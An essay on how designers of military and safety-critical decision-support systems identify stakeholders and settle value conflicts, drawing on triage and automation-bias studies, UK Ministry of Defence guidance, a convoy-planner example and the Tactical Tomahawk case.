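# Choosing stakeholders and settling value conflicts in the design of military and safety-critical decision-support systems

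## What a decision-support system aims at, and for whom

A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks or recommends options for a person who keeps formal authority over the decision. Such systems date from the 1970s, and hospitals, aircraft and armed forces rely on them. The early ones ran on elaborate decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift in military systems from these rules to models trained on data. The newer systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for a commander.

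Software can rank options only after someone has settled what makes one option better than another. This standard is the system's objective, and it consists of the measures of success, the weights on those measures and the limits that every recommendation must stay within. Designers may write the objective down, or it may follow from settings that nobody thought of as an objective. Either way, it affects who gets help first and who faces which risks.

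### How advice steers a decision

A decision-support system's objective can cause harm even when a person makes the final decision. For example, a cockpit alert may sound when another aircraft comes too close. The pilot decides how to respond, but also relies on the alert when it is silent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automation. In errors of commission people act on wrong advice, and in errors of omission they fail to act because no alert sounded. Whoever sets the distance that triggers the alert therefore also influences what pilots overlook.

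In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) studied a tool for hospital triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The tool recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 for each arriving patient, and nurses can overrule it. The share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% in the 180 days before three American emergency departments introduced the tool to 35.4% in the 180 days after. Patients at those levels commonly go to a fast track, while patients at level 3 typically wait longer. Because the study compares periods before and after the tool was introduced, other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the increase.

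A target list influences a commander in much the same way, because it affects which sites the staff examine first and which they never examine. Kahn and colleagues tried to measure how much such advice sways people. They gave an aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. The participant then received advice, said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer.

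In the rounds where participants could check the answer by eye, the public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9% of trials. The cadets did so less often, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read a sentence describing the adviser as extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. The cadets were students looking at pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over to officers in combat.

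People also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it. A recommendation influences a decision but does not determine it. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns about the opposite extreme, a user who launches an attack based solely on the software's output, and calls such a user a "human rubber stamp".

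### Open and silent objectives

Some objectives can be inspected. According to the ICRC, commanders in some armed forces use software that estimates how many civilians an attack would incidentally kill or injure when they judge whether the attack is proportionate. The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a force sets a maximum for the software's estimate, that maximum is part of the objective, and critics can find and dispute it. But *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, objects that numeric thresholds replace complex legal and ethical judgements, and that humanitarian concerns often fade behind the numbers.

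Other objectives are contained in settings that look purely technical, such as the triage tool's training labels (the outcomes that the model learns to predict). The developers chose three: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and admission to hospital. None of these labels records pain, so severe pain raises a patient's priority only as far as it predicts one of the three outcomes. The admission label records what staff did with earlier patients, so their habits carry over into the recommendations for later ones.

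The developers also had to choose the probability of critical care or surgery at which the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Lowering this threshold means the tool misses fewer emergencies, but more patients who could have waited move ahead of others. No threshold removes both errors unless the predictions are perfect, so choosing one means deciding which error the hospital would rather tolerate. Target recommendation involves the same choice. Kahn and colleagues conclude from press reporting that Israel's use of Lavender, a system that generates targeting recommendations in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. All else equal, a lower level puts more people on the target list, including more who do not belong there.

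The default order of options also affects what a system aims at. Most systems have to put some option at the top of the screen, and Wood and colleagues warn that the framing of options can undermine careful judgement. If a system sorts options by speed by default, speed is the objective for any user who takes the first entry.

A decision-support system can also leave out a harm that no one chose to ignore. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) discusses an attack on an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. A model of the grid can estimate how long the power will be out and how that will affect hospitals and water pumps, which is more than a hurried staff could work out alone. But databases rarely include improvised repairs or the informal routes by which aid arrives, and they don't easily capture the long-term damage when a nearby school closes. These harms drop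 out of the comparison because the model represents them badly, even if the commander would have given them great weight.

Similar sensors and algorithms can serve different objectives. The ICRC suggests that armed forces could build tools specifically to protect civilians, for instance by tracking where they are and alerting troops to their presence. These tools would use much of the same technology as a system for finding targets.

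### Stakeholders, values and conflicts

A stakeholder is a person or group that can affect the system or is affected by it. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, like the triage nurse or the targeting officer. Indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it, like the patient or the family living next to the substation. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* has a useful clarification here: the distinction concerns the route by which the effect arrives, and an indirect stakeholder may suffer more than any user. (The chapter leaves out the company that designs a product and its investors, on the grounds that designers should serve the public. For military systems that exclusion would be unhelpful, since suppliers and commanders often choose the settings.)

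Some definitions of decision-support systems consider only the user. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, report a definition from work for the German Army under which such systems exist "for the support of the military commander and his staff". By that definition, a system can succeed completely even if it harms people nobody considered.

Value sensitive design is a design method that combines conceptual, empirical and technical study of the values of direct and indirect stakeholders. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) ask designers to justify including or leaving out each stakeholder group. Designers can use several procedures to list the stakeholders. They then need elicitation, which is any procedure for finding out what stakeholders value and what they would give up for it.

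In this literature, a value is something that a person or group considers important in life, such as safety, fairness or accountability. Van de Poel (2024) points out in *Design for values* that discrimination is not morally valuable even if people consider it important to treat another race or gender worse. Designers therefore have to examine the values that stakeholders express. Van de Poel does not conclude that designers or their clients may simply substitute their own values, and suggests that the scrutiny could take the form of collective moral deliberation.

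A value conflict is a design choice in which two or more values favour different options and none plainly overrides the others. If one value always overrode the rest, designers could simply rank the options by that value. A designer working alone can face such a conflict. In van de Poel's example, a lighter car body saves fuel but leaves less scope for airbags and anti-lock brakes, so sustainability conflicts with safety.

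Disagreement between stakeholders is a separate problem. They may dispute whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means or what it requires of the design. For example, a pilot and a medic might agree that safety comes first but mean different people's safety.

### From a value to a design requirement

A value such as accountability is too vague for an engineer to build. Van de Poel's values hierarchy makes values concrete through three levels, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm defines what respecting the value means in a particular context, and a design requirement is specific enough for someone to implement and test.

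Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, derives two norms from the value of accountability. People should be able to see how the weapon reaches its decisions, and they should have insight into its algorithm. The first norm requires displaying the decision tree, the sensor images and the variables behind a choice, such as the percentage of collateral damage in different attack scenarios. The second requires a screen that shows the algorithm in readable form and a way to download the changes it has made through learning, so that an independent body such as a war tribunal could study them.

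Most of these requirements would suit a decision-support system equally well. None of them follows logically from the word "accountability" alone. Another designer might have started with the norm that a named officer must sign every strike, and ended up with a signature log and no decision tree. Designers can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up, asking what each requirement is for, which can expose a value that nobody had stated. If an old specification requires a recommendation within two seconds, the underlying value is probably speed, which will conflict with accountability because an officer needs time to read all those variables.

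The hierarchy makes such a conflict visible. It does not settle it.

### Three flight plans

An invented example shows what settling a value conflict involves. A medical evacuation planner proposes three helicopter flights and scores each from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) on the survival of the wounded, the safety of the crew and the safety of civilians below.

| Plan | Survival of the wounded | Safety of the crew | Safety of civilians | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with equal weights | Lowest score |
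|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 76 | 66.7 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 55 | 67 | 65 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 76.7 | 60 |

The planner needs an aggregation rule, which combines the interests of several stakeholders into one ranking. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight for its importance, adds the results and ranks the plans by total. If the medical command sets the weights at 0.6 for survival and 0.2 each for crew and civilians, plan A scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 76, the highest total. One point of survival then counts as much as three points of crew safety, so A wins despite its crew score of 40. With equal weights, C wins by a wide margin. If crew and civilians split the remaining weight equally, A overtakes C once the weight on survival passes 0.5.

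Under a priority order, a lower-ranked aim matters only when options tie on every higher-ranked aim. If survival ranks first, A wins, and it would still win with a crew score of zero. If crew or civilians rank first, C wins.

A threshold is a minimum or maximum that an option must meet whatever its other merits. Suppose every score must reach 50 and the planner then picks the remaining plan with the highest survival score. A fails on its crew score, and B beats C on survival by 70 to 60. But the result depends heavily on the minimum chosen. A minimum of 40 lets A back in, 60 leaves only C, and 65 leaves no plan at all. A weighted sum would also rarely pick B, because it does so only if the weight on civilians is below about 0.05. An officer who sets the threshold at 50, perhaps to protect everyone, therefore gets the plan that suits someone who gives civilians almost no weight.

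The maximin rule picks the option whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 40, 55 and 60, so the rule picks C. The planner must assume that scores for different groups can be compared, so that 55 for civilians is worse than 60 for the wounded. Theorists dispute when such comparisons hold.

The crew score lowest under plan A, the civilians under B and the wounded under C. The choice of rule and weights therefore determines, before any helicopter takes off, who bears the risk. If the screen shows only the winning plan, the duty officer may never notice this. IoF2020's guide to value-based design, *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, includes a requirement that would help: a system that respects its users' autonomy should show the rival options with their pros and cons. Here that means showing all three plans and all nine scores. The officer might then look for a fourth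 plan that avoids the conflict, which Van de Poel calls innovation.

Even a full display covers only the people the designers scored. If they leave out the civilian column, the maximin rule picks B, the plan that is worst for civilians, even though the rule and the flights are the same. Any decision-support system therefore raises the questions of whom its designers counted and what settled the conflict.

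## How designers draw up the list of stakeholders

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936 Part 1, 2024), a Ministry of Defence directive, requires any team that builds or uses an AI system for the British armed forces to identify everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it. Its examples include the ministry's own staff, civilians and the targets of military action. The team must then assess the effects on each group and be able to show that the benefits outweigh any harm.

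The rule is broad, but it doesn't help a team find these people. The ministry's Stakeholder Identification Tool, part of the guidance in JSP 936 Part 2, is meant for that and sorts people into six roles. The training card *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?* defines the roles. The general public can't get Part 2 itself, according to a companion card, *Supporting Resources*. A team at King's College London under the ethicist David Whetham won the contract to develop such training material for AI developers, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024).

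### A convoy planner and six roles

To illustrate the roles, suppose an army has to supply a base on the far side of a town and buys a route-planning system for its convoys. A logistics officer enters the cargo and departure time, the system ranks three routes by travel time and risk of ambush, and the convoy commander picks one. The main road runs past the market, the ring road runs past a school and a clinic, and the river road crosses an old bridge. The system learned from records of earlier convoys and social media posts about roadblocks, and it also uses live video from drones above the town.

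JSP 936 covers decision-support software for logistics planning, which attracts less attention than software for finding targets. The Ministry of Defence's ethics panel discussed this imbalance in December 2025. Systems that staff use before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it, according to the panel's minutes (*AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025).

| Role | Who belongs to it | In the convoy planner |
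|---|---|---|
| Creators | People who make the system, its documentation and its training, and those who own, buy or maintain it | Supplier, data engineers, procurement manager |
| Operators | People who give the system inputs and receive its outputs | Logistics officer |
| Executors | People who decide with the system's help, sometimes the operators themselves | Convoy commander |
| Decision subjects | People whom the executors' decisions affect | Drivers, residents, enemy fighters |
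| Data subjects | People whose data helped to train the system | Earlier drivers, authors of the posts |
| Examiners | People who audit, test or investigate the system, sometimes its own creators | Testers, military lawyers |

Four of the six roles belong to people who make, run or check the system. Almost everyone affected by the chosen route falls into a single role, decision subjects. Drivers, shopkeepers and enemy fighters therefore share a category, although they want very different things from the planner. A hurried team could list only drivers under that role and overlook the other groups. The directive partly guards against this by requiring the team to assess the impact on each stakeholder group rather than each role.

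It is less clear whether a bystander fits any of the roles. Suppose a farmer from another district brings vegetables to the market. If the convoy blocks the road and her load spoils, the commander's decision has affected her, so she is a decision subject. (The card's own example is civilians living in the area of operations. A team that took the example for the definition would miss her.)

Suppose instead that no convoy passes that day, but a drone films the farmer and the planner uses the video to estimate the size of the crowd. No executor has made a decision that affects her. She isn't a data subject either, because that role covers people whose data trained the system, and the planner only uses this video as input. On a literal reading, she has no role, even though an army now holds a record of where she was. She would become a data subject if the supplier later retrained the planner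 on the footage.

The card is a condensed version of the tool, so the full wording in Part 2 may close this gap. The broader rule in Part 1 would cover her anyway, because the use of the system affects her privacy. But a team that treats the six roles as a complete list would be applying a narrower standard than the directive sets.

### The tool's place in the approval process

*The UK's AI Principles*, another of the cards, places the tool second in a sequence. A team begins with five questions: what the system is for, why it needs AI, whom it might affect and how, where people will use it, and how it might fail. It then uses the stakeholder tool, followed by one-page question sheets on the ministry's five ethical principles. The question about whom the system might affect already covers indirect and unintended effects, so a team that answered it carefully would probably list the farmer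 before opening the tool.

The team also rates the project's residual ethical risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. The rating is based on impact and likelihood, and it determines who has to approve the project. Under JSP 936, the service or agency that runs the project can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the committee that approves investments. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

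Government scientists presented a version of the risk toolkit to the ethics panel in September 2024. Under that version, a team first rates its own project, then should engage experts and stakeholders if the project scores medium or higher. The team therefore decides whether it needs to hear from outsiders before it has heard from any. The convoy team might expect nothing worse than delayed traffic, give its project a low rating and never meet the clinic manager, who could have explained that ambulances have no other way in. Even one conversation with someone from the town before the first rating would help a lot.

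According to the card *How do you identify ethical risk?*, Part 2 contains one-page method cards on whom to approach and how, which can help with such conversations. Some projects may also warrant an independent ethics panel, according to the same card. Urgent projects may handle risk differently, but *The UK's AI Principles* rejects speed as a reason to skip ethics: "Doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage."

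All of this may change. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the adoption of responsible AI practices across the department as being at a "formative stage". By December 2025 officials were asking the ethics panel how to refresh the policy. In June 2026 the defence secretary and four other defence leaders wrote to all staff, in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), that they would bring forward a new strategic approach to AI and develop the legal and ethical framework for its use. Most of the letter is about adopting AI faster. (Stakeholder lists also have a place in the ministry's general safety policy. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 11* (2026), revised in September, has a section on identifying stakeholders.)

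### Three other procedures

In value sensitive design, the team lists the direct stakeholders first, then the indirect ones. It lists roles rather than individuals because one person can hold several. For example, a driver who grew up in the town is a direct stakeholder at work and an indirect one when visiting family there.

The team then looks for excluded stakeholders, the people missing from its list. Friedman, Hendry and Borning describe a toolkit for this called stakeholder tokens. Participants make a token for each group, lay the tokens out, separate core groups from peripheral ones and discuss who has no token. The list of indirect stakeholders can grow very long, so *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) suggests giving priority to groups the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat.

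The planning theorist Werner Ulrich starts one step earlier. In *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983), Ulrich argues that every plan rests on boundary judgements, which are decisions about which facts and which people count as relevant. Critical systems heuristics is Ulrich's method for exposing them. It consists of twelve questions in four groups:

- Motivation: whose interests does the plan serve, what is its purpose, and what is the measure of success?
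- Power: who decides, which resources do they control, and which conditions lie outside their control?
- Knowledge: who counts as an expert, what expertise does the plan rely on, and what is supposed to guarantee that it works?
- Legitimacy: who speaks for the people who bear the effects without being involved, what chance do those people have to challenge the plan, and whose view of the world underlies it?

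The team answers each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The first nine questions concern the people involved, who supply the plan's purpose, power and knowledge, and the last three concern the people affected. A team can start with the last three to hear from the affected before experts set the terms of the discussion. Ulrich argues for listening to laypeople on the grounds that expertise doesn't settle boundary judgements. An engineer knows more than a shopkeeper about route optimisation, but can't use that knowledge to show that lost market days are irrelevant. An Australian project on autonomous weapons has also used the method.

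The salience model comes from management research and addresses a different question, namely which stakeholders get managers' attention. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) set it out in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*. For each group, the analyst asks whether managers see it as having power (the means to impose its will), legitimacy (a claim that others regard as proper) and urgency (a claim that is important to the group and can't wait). The more of these attributes managers see in a group, the more attention they pay to it.

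A group with power and a legitimate, urgent claim is a definitive stakeholder. A group with such a claim but no power is a dependent stakeholder, and it relies on someone stronger to take up its cause. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of the residents around Prince William Sound after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil there in 1989.

Since the model describes whom managers pay attention to, it is a poor guide to whom they should pay attention to. A team that used it to decide whom to consult would reproduce the existing balance of power in the software. The model would be more useful at the end of the process, as a warning about which groups on the list are likely to be ignored.

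### What each procedure finds in the town

The table applies the four procedures to six groups. The last column is partly guesswork, because it depends on how the convoy commander sees each group.

| Group | Six British roles | Value sensitive design | Critical systems heuristics | Salience model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers waiting at the base | Decision subjects | Indirect | Involved, as beneficiaries | Definitive, since the command backs their claim |
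| Supplier | Creator | Easily missed | Involved, as expert | Power and legitimacy |
| Residents on the chosen route | Decision subjects | Indirect | Affected | Dependent: legitimacy and urgency |
| Residents on the other two routes | Easily missed | Indirect, if the team studies every route | Affected, if someone speaks for them | Legitimacy at most |
| Farmer whom the drone films | No role on a literal reading | Indirect | Affected, if someone speaks for her | Probably none |
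| Enemy fighters | Decision subjects | Indirect | Affected | Power and urgency |

The British tool is good at finding people inside the system's supply chain. It explicitly lists the people who maintain the software, audit it or had their data used to train it, whom a team using another method could easily forget. Value sensitive design has the simplest test for outsiders, so it includes the farmer. But a tired team can fill the category "anyone affected" with one word, such as "civilians".

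Unlike the other procedures, critical systems heuristics directly addresses who benefits. The soldiers at the base get the fuel, while the town gets the traffic, the risk of an ambush, and perhaps some security if the base protects it. A team that writes this down will find it harder to describe a faster route as an improvement for everyone. The method's weakness is that it needs people who can speak for the affected, and the team may not have any.

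Under the salience model, enemy fighters have as many attributes as the residents. Mitchell and colleagues call groups with power and urgency but no legitimacy "dangerous". They were uneasy that including such groups in a typology of stakeholders might seem to dignify them, but they kept the category because managers who fail to identify a dangerous group can't prepare for it. This is plainly right for the convoy planner, since estimating the risk of ambush means modelling what the fighters want. That is a reason to study the fighters, but it doesn't settle whether designers owe them anything.

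### Should everyone affected count?

JSP 936 and value sensitive design both rely on some version of the all-affected principle. In political theory the principle usually concerns who may take part in a decision. A version for designers could run as follows:

1. People who make a decision owe consideration to anyone whose important interests it may advance or set back.
2. Whoever sets a decision-support system's objective shares in the decisions that the system influences.
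3. Those decisions affect people who neither use the system nor belong to the organisation that owns it.
4. Being an outsider does not reduce a person's interests to nothing.
5. Designers therefore owe consideration to everyone whose important interests the system may affect.

The claims about influence and effects on outsiders are mostly factual, and for military systems they are hard to deny. The moral claims are more open to dispute, because many people think an army owes more to its own soldiers than to strangers. That view is compatible with the argument, which only requires that outsiders count for something. A commander may give the drivers extra weight and still have to consider the children on the ring road.

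One objection is that the principle sets no limit on who counts as affected. A convoy route affects the residents, but also the drivers' families, the traders who supply the market and, very slightly, everyone who buys fuel. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, adds that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who belongs to it. Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on many questions means nearly everyone in the world.

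Designers can apply this argument without counting the whole world as stakeholders. If the convoy team counts only people along the recommended route, it has used the planner's output to choose whose interests the planner should consider. The team has to count the people along all three routes before the planner ranks them. Because the argument is limited to "important" interests, it excludes people who buy fuel. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue instead, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Someone still has to judge which interests are important or how large each stake is, so there is still a boundary. Ulrich would say that the team should at least write it down where others can challenge it.

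The other objection is that the principle gives enemy fighters a say. Letting them help choose the route would be absurd, but the principle only requires designers to count their interests. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the example of four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice affects all four deeply, and she might owe them honesty and a kind answer, but none of them has a right to vote on it.

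The residents' interests can enter the planner as a measure, such as the expected delay to ambulances, without giving the residents a veto over military movements. JSP 936 similarly requires teams to weigh the effects on each group but doesn't require them to let any group decide. Under this approach, however, someone else judges what the residents' interests are, and can get them wrong. The team may assume that people want convoys to pass quickly, when they would accept slower convoys at fixed hours so they could keep their children indoors. Consulting residents helps correct such mistakes even when they have no vote.

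Designers can count the fighters' interests without counting all of their aims. The fighters' interest in being able to surrender or in receiving care when wounded gets some weight, and the law of war protects it, but their wish to destroy the convoy can get none. JSP 936 similarly distinguishes a capability's harmful effects from its intended military effects, but it still requires teams to show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider harm.

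There is also a practical reason to keep enemies on the list. Leaving them out works only if the army knows who they are, and the planner can get this wrong. If it learns to treat groups of young men near the bridge as a sign of ambush, it will mistake some residents waiting for a bus for fighters. A team that has struck "enemy fighters" from its list has no reason to ask what happens to those residents. So I think the ministry is right to include adversaries, provided that the team understands this only as a duty to consider them.

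### Secrecy and proxies

Even a team that accepts this duty may be unable to talk to the people concerned. *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?* contrasts decision subjects who work for the ministry, such as staff whose career postings a system assigns, with those who belong to an enemy force under surveillance. A team can ask the staff, but direct engagement with the enemy force may be impossible. The army could reach the residents of the town, but a public meeting about convoy routes would show attackers where to set an ambush.

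JSP 936 recognises that security, privacy and intellectual property can limit what a team can explain. Where a team has good reasons not to show stakeholders everything, it should find another way to help them understand the system well enough. For the planner, the team could ask residents about school hours, market days and the clinic's access road without showing them a map of routes. This would take little effort and give the designers much of the information they need.

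Publishing the resulting rules is harder. If the army announces that convoys never pass the school in the morning, an attacker can rule out one road at that time. The army might reasonably keep the exact rule secret and let an outside examiner with a security clearance check that it exists and that the planner follows it. But a team can also use secrecy to avoid an awkward conversation, so a useful test for each secret is whether the enemy could use it or whether it would only embarrass the supplier.

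When the team can't ask people directly, someone has to represent them. Friedman, Kahn and Borning prefer representatives from the affected group and accept advocates only when that isn't possible. In the town, the clinic manager and a market trader would be fairly good representatives, because they know local conditions and would suffer from a bad route themselves. An aid organisation might know less about the town but could speak more freely. An army lawyer knows the law that protects the residents but may never have met any of them.

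The ministry's ethics panel is partly made up of proxies. Its members come from defence, academia, industry and civil society, and they include Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns on the harm that weapons cause. The panel can question a policy, but it can't tell a convoy team which road the ambulances use. Proxies also disagree with the people they represent, and those people usually never find out, so a team should record who spoke for whom and go back to the residents once it is safe.

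### Detecting clashes between values in written requirements

After listing the stakeholders, a team still has to find out where they disagree. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) presents a method for requirements that involve monitoring people. The method would apply to the planner's drone video.

An engineer first rewrites each requirement in a controlled language, a form of English with a fixed sentence structure and 87 permitted verbs. Every requirement ends with a list of relevant stakeholders. For each requirement, each listed stakeholder then picks the value that matters most to them from 56 catalogued by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and explains the choice in a sentence. Schwartz placed these values on a two-dimensional map, with compatible values close together and opposing ones far apart. The software measures the distance between two stakeholders' values on this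 map and rescales it to a conflict score from 0 to 1.

In one example, a factory tracks its workers by GPS in dangerous areas. A worker picks freedom, a manager picks authority and a product owner picks protection. The conflict between the worker and the manager gets a score of 0.55, which is in the top quarter of all possible scores, while the conflict between the manager and the product owner gets about 0.27. An engineer would therefore raise the conflict between the worker and the manager first at the next meeting. The score is meant to set the meeting's agenda, and the stakeholders still have to resolve the conflict themselves.

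Most of the evaluation concerns the language rather than the score. Pfister and colleagues reviewed 1,596 requirements from five public datasets and found 117 that involved monitoring people. They used 92 to build the language and kept 25 for testing. The language expressed 19 of those 25 fully and 6 partly. Of 84 requirements from other datasets, it expressed 66 fully and 15 partly, and failed on 3. It also expressed all 20 requirements for a drone system at least partly. This suggests that engineers can write most monitoring requirements in the language, although several people who tried it made mistakes.

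The evidence that the score detects real conflicts is much weaker. Of 17 researchers and engineers surveyed after looking at the software, 16 thought it quite or extremely likely to make conflicts easier to spot. Pfister and colleagues also interviewed one expert, who liked the idea. But nobody checked the scores against conflicts in an actual project, and the survey covered people who build systems, not the people whom systems monitor. Pfister and colleagues call the score a naïve baseline. They lacked Schwartz's underlying data and had to work from distances on the map, and they warn that a low score doesn't show that no conflict exists.

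That last limit could be serious for the convoy planner. Suppose a driver and a resident both choose protection. The driver means protection from ambush and wants the ring road, while the resident means protection for the children at the school there. Their conflict score is zero because they picked the same point on the map. Someone would have to read their written explanations to find the clash.

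The score also depends on the list of stakeholders at the end of each requirement. If the engineer leaves out the farmer, the software can't find a conflict with her. Pfister and colleagues suggest that language models could one day propose stakeholders' values from invented profiles, which would appeal to a team that can't visit the town. When they had a language model write the 20 drone requirements, though, experts who knew the system rejected 6 and edited 4 more. A team that used a model to propose the residents' values would need someone who knew the town equally well to check the results.

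## The Tactical Tomahawk missile: an early military case

In the early 2000s Mary Cummings, an engineer who later taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on a decision-support system for a job that nobody had ever done. Unlike the convoy team, who could ask a logistics officer how convoys work, she had no experienced operators to consult. The Tomahawk is the United States Navy's long-range cruise missile. Planners chose the target of older versions before launch, and nobody could change it afterwards. The new Tactical Tomahawk would accept a new target in flight, so somebody would have to watch the missiles and redirect them.

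Cummings and Guerlain report in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* that the Navy foresaw launching up to 128 missiles in one strike, from as far as 1,000 miles away. The Navy also wanted missiles that could circle until an emergent target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher whose position is unknown until it starts transmitting.

Designers normally begin by studying people who already do the work. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, a paper on the same project, explains that the usual methods need an established field of work or existing users, and that this project had neither. So Cummings had to work out from the task itself what a controller would need. She later presented the project to engineering teachers as an example of value sensitive design, with its conceptual, technical and empirical parts.

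### The values and the conflict

In the conceptual part, Cummings started from Friedman and colleagues' list of values for technology in general. She judged that accountability, informed consent and above all human welfare mattered for weapons, though it is hard to see how anyone living near a target could give informed consent. To make human welfare more specific, she used two principles from the law of war, proportionality and discrimination. Discrimination requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and aim only at military targets.

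Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an interface can become a "moral buffer", a layer of distance that lets people feel less responsible for what they do. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see that person and only 35% when they couldn't. A missile controller is much further from the people harmed, and can also blame the computer's recommendation. Older Tomahawk strikes took months to plan, and Cummings feared that commanders might redirect the new missiles without similar deliberation.

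The controller and the commander therefore needed speed and a bearable workload, while the people near the target needed each strike to be scrutinized. These needs conflicted because each missile can reach an emergent target only for a limited time, sometimes a few minutes. A slow decision can lose the chance to strike, but a mistaken strike also has to be caught within that time. A screen that recommends a missile saves time and effort, but also makes it easy to approve a strike without examining it.

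The new capability created risks for civilians, but a commander could also use it to steer a missile away from a site where civilians had just appeared, which was impossible with the older versions.

### Which steps to automate

For the technical part, Cummings and Guerlain used a decision ladder, a diagram that the engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1976. One side of the ladder lists the steps for understanding a situation, the top represents the judgement, and the other side lists the steps for acting on that judgement. Between the steps, the diagram records what the decision-maker knows. If a computer takes over some steps, the designer can see what knowledge the person will never acquire.

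They combined the ladder with a ten-level scale of automation. The table shows six of the levels, with invented examples for the missile task.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The controller works out the options from raw data |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every missile that could reach the target |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen highlights one missile |
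| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | The missile turns unless the controller objects within ten seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The missile turns and the controller gets a message |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The missile turns |

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system operated at Level 6 during the Iraq war, giving its operators ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Cummings reports that the system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aviators, partly because of confusing displays and poor training.

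Different steps appeared to suit different levels of the ladder. Finding the missiles that can reach a new target means checking each one for enough fuel, the right warhead and so on. Checking 128 missiles would overwhelm a person, and the rules are clear, so Cummings and Guerlain recommended at least level 7. Choosing among the candidates differs because there is no agreed definition of the best missile. The controller may know from an intelligence report that another target will probably appear soon, or that one missile is losing its communications link. An algorithm that lacks this information can recommend the wrong missile. For this step, it was less clear whether the computer should still offer a recommendation and leave the decision to the controller.

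### Testing a recommendation on paper

The empirical part addressed this with 64 engineering undergraduates at the University of Virginia, who trained for about an hour and a half. Six other students dropped out after failing a quiz on how to read the display. Each participant then handled two scenarios, with a spoken briefing, a projected map and a printed matrix of missiles and targets. They circled the missile they would redirect while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch.

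In one of the two scenarios, the matrix also showed the computer's advice as a circle beside each candidate. A darker circle meant that the missile fitted the target better. The algorithm considered the time to impact, the priorities of missile and target, and how long the missile could keep circling. Half of the students also had intelligence that the algorithm couldn't take into account and that made its top recommendation wrong.

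Students decided significantly faster with the advice (p < 0.001), whether it was right or wrong. The advice made no significant difference to how often they chose the correct missile (p = 0.222), but students given wrong advice made more mistakes than students given right advice (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain took this as a sign of automation bias, though they note that their test doesn't establish cause and effect.

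The evidence for bias is weaker than the p-value suggests. Students with wrong advice also had a harder problem, because they had to weigh an intelligence report against the matrix. Some might have made the same mistake without advice. The statistical test is also designed for paired answers, but right and wrong advice went to different students. An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, cited by Cummings and Guerlain, provides a better comparison. It tested pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse.

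### Dividing the work instead of weighting the values

For the next prototype, Cummings and Guerlain had the computer find the candidate missiles and let the controller choose among them without a recommendation. They planned to reconsider this after more testing. The automated search saves time and reduces workload, while leaving the choice to the controller supports closer scrutiny of the candidates. Dividing the work this way meant that nobody had to decide how many seconds of delay to accept for that scrutiny.

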